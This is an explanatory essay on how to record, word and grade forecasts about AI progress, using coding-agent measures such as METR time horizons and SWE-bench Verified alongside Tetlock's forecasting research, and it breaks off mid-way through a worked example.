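# Recording and grading predictions about AI progress, with the track record on coding agents

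## What a dated AI forecast is and what coding forecasts measure

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement made on a known date about what will be true by a later date. Researchers, company executives, survey panels and independent writers all make forecasts about artificial intelligence. Many of these forecasts concern AI systems that write software, partly because a computer can check much of that work automatically. The checks give forecasters a series of measurements to extrapolate from and, later, to compare their forecasts with. Once the later date has passed, someone has to decide whether the forecast came true, or what value the predicted quantity reached. That decision is called the forecast's resolution, and its difficulty depends largely on how the forecast was worded.

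On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published forecasts for the end of that year. One was for METR's "50% time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled human needs for the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Cotra recalled in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her median for the best system at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would by then have fully automated AI research and development, supplying all the ideas as well as the implementation. These forecasts are for 31 December 2026, so they are unresolved as of late November.

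In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the writer spent an afternoon at METR's office and left feeling that, if the group's measurements are even close to correct, "things are about to get very weird".

On 1 January 2027, anyone can compare the longest time horizon METR has published with Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. Her 10% forecast has an equally clear date but a threshold that is harder to check, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether the people inside an AI company have become unnecessary. The journalist's remark cannot be checked because it doesn't set a deadline or define a measure of weirdness, and it also doesn't give a probability.

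Much public talk about AI is specific in some respects but too vague in others to grade. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, quotes a claim then circulating on social media that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks of over an hour. The claim has a deadline but no usable threshold, because two honest people could watch the same system and disagree about whether the job was reasonable. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, warned in November 2026 of "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Most people would recognise those events if they happened, but "a reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%, and nobody can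 score the warning without knowing which.

Forecasters quantify their uncertainty in a few standard ways. A probability forecast attaches a percentage to a yes-or-no event. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, and added that his guesses were rather unstable. A median forecast gives the quantity or date that the forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. An interval forecast gives a range and the probability that the true value falls inside it. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, 15 and 40 hours, form an interval with a 60% probability. Together with her median of 24 hours, they imply an 80% probability that the time horizon exceeds 15 hours, a 50% probability that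 it exceeds 24 and a 20% probability that it exceeds 40.

A single outcome cannot refute a 10% forecast, because events with that probability should happen one time in ten. Judging such probabilities requires a set of forecasts and a scoring rule.

### Goals, scenarios, conditions and sales claims

Readers often grade several other kinds of dated statement as if they were forecasts. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports OpenAI's goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sensibly adopt a goal that it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of reaching, and if it misses the date, its beliefs may still have been accurate. The goal becomes a forecast only when somebody attaches a probability to it.

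A scenario describes one course of events in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. Its fast path, as Ramez Naam recounts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, has AI models completing software tasks of several months' length by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. Detail makes a scenario vivid but improbable as a whole. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. The group publishes its forecasts separately from the scenario. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software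 engineering. The definition is precise, but no company is likely to test it by making that choice, so even this forecast will be open to some dispute when it falls due.

A conditional forecast applies only if some other condition is met. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed AI development and the world still had nothing close to a superintelligence able to automate AI research by the end of 2028. If governments or companies do slow development, the forecast doesn't count for or against him. To work out his overall expectation for 2028, a reader would also need the probability of a slowdown and a forecast of what would happen if there were one.

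Sales claims come from people who earn more when others believe them. They tend to be in the present tense or to promise something "soon", so they set no deadline. True figures can also be used to sell. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over time-horizon scores and that investors watch the chart closely. Such a figure can be a sound starting point for a forecast if the forecaster knows who measured it and how.

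### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps by reading, writing and running code. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, an ordinary program that connects the model to tools such as a command line and a file editor. Agentic coding is the use of coding agents.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a bug report from a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, who found that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent receives the report and a copy of the library's code. The model might first output a command to search for the function. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then opens the right file, perhaps runs the failing input to reproduce the crash, writes a change and runs the input again. This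 loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A person or a set of tests then has to judge the edited code.

The scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does. OpenAI noted that on a smaller version of the same benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A forecast that names a model but no scaffold therefore leaves room for a tenfold difference in score.

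### Benchmark scores: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the team behind the original SWE-bench, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 of the original's tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. For each issue, the agent receives the text of the report and the project's code, but not the tests used to grade its fix. Some of those tests failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it, and they check whether the agent solved the problem. Others passed both before and after, and they check whether the agent broke other parts of the program. The agent resolves an issue only if both groups of tests pass, and its score is the percentage of issues it resolves.

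The score therefore measures how often an agent can fix a described fault in an established Python project. Most of the fixes are small. The developers judged that 196 of the 500 would take an engineer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The score doesn't measure how well an agent can build a new system, choose what to build or write code that colleagues can maintain. The issues and their fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

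Published scores are not always comparable either. The research organisation Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 issues and upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which is now labelled "Flawed". A forecast of "90% on SWE-bench Verified" therefore has to specify whose evaluation it refers to.

### Time horizon at 50% and at 80%

A percentage score has a ceiling and no natural unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed human working time as the unit instead. For most of the tasks in its collection, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages their successful times (with a geometric mean, so that one very slow attempt counts for less). For the others it relies on experts' estimates or on completion times from quality checks. Long tasks depend heavily on such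 estimates: in its January 2026 collection METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR then runs an agent on the tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). With b equal to 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours; with b equal to 0.5, it has one of 45 minutes. A forecast of "time horizon" without a success rate is thus badly incomplete.

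METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

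METR lists several ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers these differences damaging. In METR's tasks, a program scores every answer, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. The measured human times come from people new to the code, who need longer than a colleague who knows it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since the benchmark has at least ranked successive models in a plausible order, but these differences do explain why the hours on the chart do not convert directly into hours of office work.

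Company data give some idea of the gap. Using internal figures from the two firms, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The 16-minute and two-to-four-hour figures can both fairly describe OpenAI's agents because they correspond to different success rates.

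The choice of tasks can change the number even more. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, and a 90% horizon more like hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. Cotra's median forecast for the same date was 24 hours. Her forecast was for METR's collection of tasks and his was for a selection much more favorable to AI, so they did not necessarily disagree.

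The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

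### Share of code and developers' speed

Other forecasts concern coding agents at work. One measure is the percentage of an organisation's new code that AI writes over a given period. This percentage can differ greatly for the same team depending on whether one counts lines that an engineer accepted from a suggestion, lines that entered the finished product, or lines that were still there six months later.

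Even a careful count of AI-written code doesn't measure the code's value or the human effort spent specifying and checking it. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an agent then starts adding 900 lines a day of tests and internal tools. The AI share is now 90%, although the engineers still do all the work they did before. The share also depends on the type of work counted. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded without help at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing inference and serving software, which runs finished models.

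Developer speed-up is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speed-up of 2 means that AI lets developers finish the work in half the time. The most reliable way to measure it is a controlled trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. Asking developers is cheaper, but they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and they may count tasks they would never have attempted without it.

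Speeding up one activity speeds up the whole job by less. If writing code fills 40% of a developer's week and AI reduces that time to nothing, the whole job goes only about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). Different measures of acceleration can also give very different results, as they did at Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that staff using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The figure came from informal polls and interviews. Over the year from October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The index measures the models and not the staff, so a forecast about "AI speeding up development" could resolve very differently depending on which measure it used.

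Speed-up also ignores cost. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September.

### How far the figures have moved since early 2025

The first four rows below come from METR's 29 January release of Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged collection of tasks (METR, 2026). These rows predate METR's March correction to its calculations. The last row follows *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

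| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

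Part of the change in measured time horizons comes from changes in how METR measures them. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR changed its tasks and testing software, although the model stayed the same. METR made that change two weeks after Cotra published her forecast.

The measured growth rate depends on the start date. In METR's January figures, the time horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they give horizons of roughly 19, 37 and 91 hours after twelve months. Three people extending the trend could therefore publish forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly five.

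Over the same months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3 at the end of 2024 to 80.9% a year later, according to figures Epoch AI published in 2026. The share of unsolved issues fell by about a third. The nine-point gain looks modest beside the fivefold increase in time horizon partly because scores cannot exceed 100%.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and since 8 May the chart has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published its next update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report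 by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

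## What public recording is for, and the objections to it

Anyone can look up what Cotra predicted in January 2026, because she published her forecasts with dates and numbers. People who recommend public recording argue that it guards against faulty memory, makes vague claims checkable, lets outsiders check people who profit from their claims, and helps forecasters improve. The evidence about memory is strong, but the evidence about improvement is thinner and comes from geopolitical forecasting, not AI.

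### Memory

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it more than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen*, a 1974 technical report that became a journal article in 1975.

Before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave a probability from 0 to 100% for each of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme. Some time after each trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given and to reconstruct any they couldn't remember. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. In all, 116 students completed both rounds.

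If memory errors were random, about half the students would have tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had given to the events that happened. The share was 67% among students asked two weeks later and 84% among those asked after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57% tended to remember lower probabilities for these, which is not clearly different from chance.

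Lines that the researchers fitted to the median answers show roughly how large the error was. Students who had originally said 20% typically remembered saying about 27% across all events, and about 61% for events they believed had happened. The 61% figure probably rests on few answers, since unlikely events seldom happened. The trips had surprised the students fairly often: by their own account, 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance took place. Yet they remembered giving a chance below 30% to very few of the events that occurred.

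Students guessing about a foreign president's travels are not AI researchers, but hindsight bias has been found in many other groups. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers that discuss it, with evidence from many countries, young and old people, and subjects as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

Making a forecast doesn't keep the forecaster from misremembering it. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecasts before the trips and had to work out what they would have said. These students showed about as much bias as the others. Being able to look up the original number does help, but a private notebook allows that as well as a public page does. Publication mainly helps other people, who can't see the notebook and otherwise can't tell whether the forecaster has left out the misses.

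### Vague claims

Recording a forecast is of little use if nobody can say what would count against it. The best evidence on how experts perform when their predictions must be specific comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years, until 2003, collecting predictions from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

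WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports a total of 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports about 28,000 predictions. The first figure is roughly three times the second, so it probably includes the rating for each outcome as a separate prediction.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. A library catalogue's review of *Superforecasting*, a later book that Tetlock co-wrote, says that about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, while about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Doctorates and access to classified information made no difference to accuracy. Begley writes in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that the more the media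 celebrated an expert, the worse that expert's forecasts were.

The way experts reasoned mattered more. Tetlock used the name "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to many subjects and often called things certain or impossible. They did worse than chance. "Foxes", who combined many sources and were willing to say "maybe", beat chance and sometimes the simple rules too. Knowledge can still help with forecasting. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that Berkeley undergraduates who answered the questions did far worse than the experts.

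Outside such a study, an expert can easily avoid being wrong. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of the Arab uprisings of 2011, which surprised governments. Intelligence analysts had often said that forces capable of causing unrest were present in Tunisia and Egypt. But those forces had been there for years or decades, so the warning was just as true in the years when nothing happened. If the analysts had been required to divide ten points between "the government falls this year" and its alternatives, someone could have checked how much they knew. Many warnings about AI also lack a date and a probability.

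Experts have little reason to accept such checks. *Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock, writing in 2005, as saying that someone with a comfortable career and almost no accountability would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to volunteer. The volunteers in his own study were anonymous. This is some reason to think that many experts would stay silent if they were scored publicly, and that private scoring might better measure a whole profession's accuracy.

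Those who do speak may hedge. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how American politicians blame the agencies both for false alarms and for missed events, even those nobody could have predicted. An analyst in that position is safest writing a report that fits either outcome. Scoring numerical probabilities weakens this incentive. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will never look foolish, but will score worse than anyone who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Hedging isn't always evasive, since the foxes said "maybe" partly because they were better judges of what they didn't know. Commentators who refuse to give a number can't be scored, but readers can give them less weight.

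A harder problem is that the questions easiest to settle are often not the ones people care about. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about how wrong the *AI 2027* scenario had been, then realised that this wouldn't count unless he registered his own predictions publicly. One of them is that the market for AI companions will at least double, which somebody could check against sales figures. Another is that AI still won't tell novel funny jokes or generate great business ideas, except by accident. This second prediction is much closer to his main argument, that language models lack the kind of thinking creativity requires, but he doesn't say who will judge the jokes.

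Greenblatt raises a similar problem in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). The AI-written share of merged code is easier to measure than the speed-up of a company's engineers, but he guessed that even a 90% share would less than double their productivity. He still thought the share was worth tracking as a weak signal. It is probably sensible to forecast both, even though graders will sometimes argue about the speed-up. Forecasters who predict only what is easy to count can build excellent records that provide little evidence about whether AI is replacing programmers.

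### Claims by interested parties

An AI company gains when investors, customers and potential employees expect rapid progress. Greenblatt argues that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress and to claim that its predictions were basically right, even though part of its plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends on people trusting what it says about AI's abilities. Commentators have interests too. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. That applies as much to people known for calling AI overhyped as to enthusiasts. A dated record lets outsiders compare a claim with what happened instead of guessing at motives.

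Journalists can keep such a record without the speaker's cooperation. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, calls the claims he saves to revisit "claim chowder". In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Gruber recalls in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that he marked his calendar at the time because he suspected the claim "would make for a laugh" a year later. When the day came, he thought the percentage might well be right but the prediction was too simple, because much of the AI-written code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

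The calendar entry evidently made Gruber reconsider a claim he had expected to mock, which counts in favor of the practice. But he gave no measurement of the percentage, and he had saved the claim because it looked likely to fail. A collection of claims chosen this way may be entertaining and even fair to each speaker, but it cannot show how accurate any speaker is overall. Hindsight bias also leads people to judge others' past forecasts too harshly, because once they know the outcome, it seems that anyone should have seen it coming.

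If critics ridicule every wrong prediction, executives may stop saying anything specific. Greenblatt worried that his own post, which judged Amodei's prediction probably false, would add to the incentive to be vague. He promised to make a point of praising AI executives who make meaningful forecasts about the next 3 to 12 months with fairly clear resolution criteria. He also said that an overconfident prediction concerned him less than a failure to admit that it was wrong, which seems the right emphasis. But a researcher's praise is unlikely to offset a week of mocking headlines. It would probably help more if critics graded people on twenty forecasts instead of one, because a single miss would then not be embarrassing.

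Some companies may not mind being mocked for a failed forecast, because a forecast of imminent automation attracts attention on the day an executive makes it, while any correction comes a year later and reaches fewer people. Robin Hanson, an economist who has tried to sell companies internal betting markets for forecasting sales and deadlines, argued in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock that audiences care much less about accuracy than they pretend. The companies he approached usually accepted that the markets were cheap and accurate but still weren't interested. A reporter had told him that a large media firm in the Washington area dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care. Hanson thinks that people follow pundits partly for their wit and prestige, and that organisations often prefer overconfident managers because such managers push their teams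 harder.

During the Second World War, Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors told him the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning.

A public record therefore doesn't punish anyone by itself. Hanson proposes a social norm that makes it shameful to disagree in public and then refuse a bet. Tetlock expected groups that did badly in fair ratings to set up fake rating systems of their own. For AI, a record may do some good even if most newspaper readers ignore it, because investors and officials have to decide whose timelines to plan around and lose something if they choose badly. That may not be enough to make them use the record, since the general also had something to lose.

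### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can influence its own outcome. The economist John Cochrane, in another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, gives the example of a bank run, which would happen today if anyone knew it would happen tomorrow. A widely read AI scenario could make itself either more or less likely to come true. A story in which one company automates its research and pulls ahead might persuade its rivals to hurry, and the forecasters would then get credit for an outcome they helped to cause. Or it might persuade a government to impose controls, and the forecasters would then look wrong because people had listened to them. Someone grading the forecast afterwards cannot separate these effects from the forecasters' skill.

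*AI 2027* was meant to provoke a reaction. Lunt quotes Scott Alexander, one of its writers, as saying that they hoped to be concrete enough for people to call the scenario totally wrong and "write their own thing", which Lunt did. Provoking rival forecasts is a much milder influence than starting a race between companies, and it is useful even if the original scenario turns out to be wrong.

Conditional forecasts can deal with part of the problem. A forecaster can give one probability for what happens if governments restrict AI development and another for what happens if they don't. Cochrane argues that economists spend most of their time on questions of this kind, and that these are the ones policymakers need answered. But only one of the conditions will come about, so nobody can check the other forecast. The problem is smaller for narrower predictions. Cotra's median of 24 hours, for example,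 is unlikely to have had much effect on the time horizons METR later measured.

### Whether scoring helps people learn

Gardner and Tetlock hold up weather forecasters as a model. Forecasters make explicit predictions, get clear feedback soon afterwards and revise, and they are among the best calibrated professional groups studied. Fischhoff and Beyth described how faulty memory might block this kind of learning. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance and is unprepared when it happens may later remember having said 50%. They may then resolve to prepare for 50% events, and be unprepared again for the next 30% event. Fischhoff and Beyth called this reasonable speculation and had no evidence of a causal link. In a 1982 passage quoted in the forum post *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff wrote that people who underestimate past surprises subject their own ideas to "inordinately weak tests".

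The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that Tetlock's team ran during a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence community. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015, and could update their answers until each question closed. All of them took the same 90-minute training course. The organisers then randomly assigned them to different forms of accountability:

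- **Outcome accountability:** the organisers judged forecasters only on their accuracy, and sent them scores as questions resolved, about three times a month.
- **Process accountability:** the organisers judged forecasters on how they worked. Half of the mark came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and citing links, and half from how useful other forecasters found their explanations.
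- **Hybrid accountability:** accuracy and process counted equally.

The researchers measured error with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes across all possible answers. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a fully confident wrong one, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group was larger on questions that opened later in the season, which is consistent with its members learning from their results. Among individuals the difference was only about 0.02, and it was not significant when the researchers used absolute instead of squared errors.

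Process accountability had one clear benefit. Explanations from the process group led other forecasters to change their predictions 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. The changes improved accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. Forecasters who want others to learn from them should therefore publish their reasoning as well as their numbers.

The team also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. The gap was large, 0.28 against 0.41, but this comparison is much less trustworthy because the team didn't randomly assign people to the comparison group. That group also used a separate website and received neither training nor feedback. A further check suggested that the training made little difference, but it couldn't rule out that the two groups contained different kinds of people, or separate the effect of answering to someone from the effect of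 seeing one's scores.

Other results are mixed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability improved calibration. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation Tetlock supervised, concludes that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or had a large element of chance, and sometimes made it worse. AI forecasting involves a good deal of both political controversy and chance.

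No study so far shows that public recording itself improves AI forecasts. The tournament volunteers were accountable to the organisers, not the public, and they predicted geopolitical events. They also had over a hundred questions and frequent results to learn from, whereas someone who forecasts AI once a year might see ten outcomes, several of which depend on the same trend. A proper test would randomly assign AI forecasters to two groups, give both the same questions, tell both their scores, and publish only one group's forecasts with names attached.

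So far, the evidence consists of individual cases. In *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), a forum user planning a career move in robotics wrote down what AI would be able to do in each of the next few years. The writer found this surprisingly helpful because it meant estimating when something would become practical, rather than just assuming it would improve over time. That benefit came before any grading, and a private list would have had the same effect. About 15 months later, the writer graded 22 of the predictions. By the writer's own count, 13 had wholly or largely come true, 6 had wholly or largely failed, and 3 were debatable. One of the debatable predictions was that new models would do "pretty much any task" with a person's guidance, and the writer realized only when grading it that this was too vague to measure. Publishing the list helped less than the writer had hoped. Some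 readers asked for probabilities and clearer wording, but few named specific predictions they thought were wrong.

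## How to write and file a forecast that can be judged later

The robotics forecaster took about 15 months to notice that "pretty much any task" was too vague to measure. A few more minutes on the wording would probably have prevented this. The wording needs to specify what will happen, which systems or people the forecast covers, how large the effect must be, the deadline, and whose evidence will be used to judge it. The forecaster then adds a probability or a range, the reasons for it, and some earlier dates for checking progress.

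In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027, AI agents would be able to do software engineering tasks that take humans eight hours or more, with at least 50% success. Khoja named METR's evaluation "and/or other publicly available evaluations" as the evidence. This is better than most public forecasts about AI, but it still has gaps.

"AI agents" could mean any system or only those that customers can use, and a forecast's result can depend on which is meant. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which was just enough for a gold medal. People had bet for years on whether AI would do this, using prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. But one market, *Will an AI publicly accessible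 before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, covered only AI that the public could use before the contest. Its creator resolved it as No because none of the publicly available models came close to gold in an independent test.

Khoja's threshold is also slightly ambiguous. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours more than a year before the deadline, but the lower end of its confidence interval was only five hours. When a skill has no natural unit, a forecaster can still set error rates. Khoja also gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to enforce chess's touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they touch. The system has to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and reasonably justify its decision in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Somebody still has to decide which cases are ambiguous, but the grade depends much less on that person's opinion.

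The words "and/or" leave it unclear whose result counts if METR and another evaluator disagree. Naming a single source solves this only if that source will report on the event. Kalshi's real-money market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets, neither of which marks the olympiad. A similar market with about $1 million of trading, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, relied on the Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics. Late in that market's trading, a contract paying $1 on Yes cost a tenth of a cent, presumably because neither body had announced a winner.

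Sources also change their methods, as METR did in 2026. Sometimes the subject of a forecast disappears. In May 2026 the creator of *What will happen in 2026* (2025), a market covering many events, had to add a rule that a stock-market listing of SpaceX would count as a listing of the AI company xAI if the two merged.

With these gaps closed, Khoja's forecast might read:

> By the end of 31 March 2027 (UTC), METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 8 hours for some AI system, whether or not the public can use it. The central estimate counts. If METR has revised its method, its newest figure for each system counts. If METR has stopped publishing time horizons, the last ones it published count. Probability: 90%.

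### Percentages, single figures and intervals

A yes-or-no probability suits an event with a natural threshold, such as a gold medal. It discards information about a quantity on a continuous scale, because Khoja's forecast, for example, resolves the same way at 9 hours as at 900. A point estimate, such as Cotra's median of 24 hours, shows how far off the forecaster was, but not whether an error of that size should have surprised her. An interval shows both if it is wide enough.

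Most people probably make their intervals too narrow. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he asked for a range that the reader thought 90% likely to contain the answer. One question asked what percentage of other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone who was unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but Carlini reported in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that at most half of the readers' ranges could contain the true figure, whatever it turned out to be.

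Carlini could therefore detect overconfidence about two years before anyone knew the answer. If the readers had been well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges would on average have contained the truth, but no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. This shows that the group as a whole was overconfident on that question, but it doesn't identify which readers were. Carlini found the same pattern across all the questions, and he thought it applied both to people who expected mass unemployment and to people who considered language models useless. His readers were volunteers with nothing at stake, and some may have given a best guess with a small margin.

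One remedy is to set each end of the range separately. Someone giving a 90% interval should be willing to bet at 19 to 1 that the value won't fall below the lower end, and to make the same bet that it won't exceed the upper end. Quantities that grow by doubling need especially wide ranges. Extending METR's trend from different start dates gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly five, even though none of them allowed for a change in the trend.

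### A worked example: "powerful AI" by early 2027

When Anthropic announced its recommendations for the White House's AI plan in March 2025, it said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had earlier described such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Greenblatt tried to restate this prediction so that it could be proved false.

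He began with what such a system would have to be able to do, and inferred three abilities from Amodei's description:

- It could do all, or virtually all, of the work of AI research and development, with progress at least about as fast as human researchers would achieve.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research work that people at any given company or laboratory can do remotely.
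- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might not be enough computing power to replace everyone at once, but Greenblatt thought there would be enough for perhaps a quarter of such work in America.

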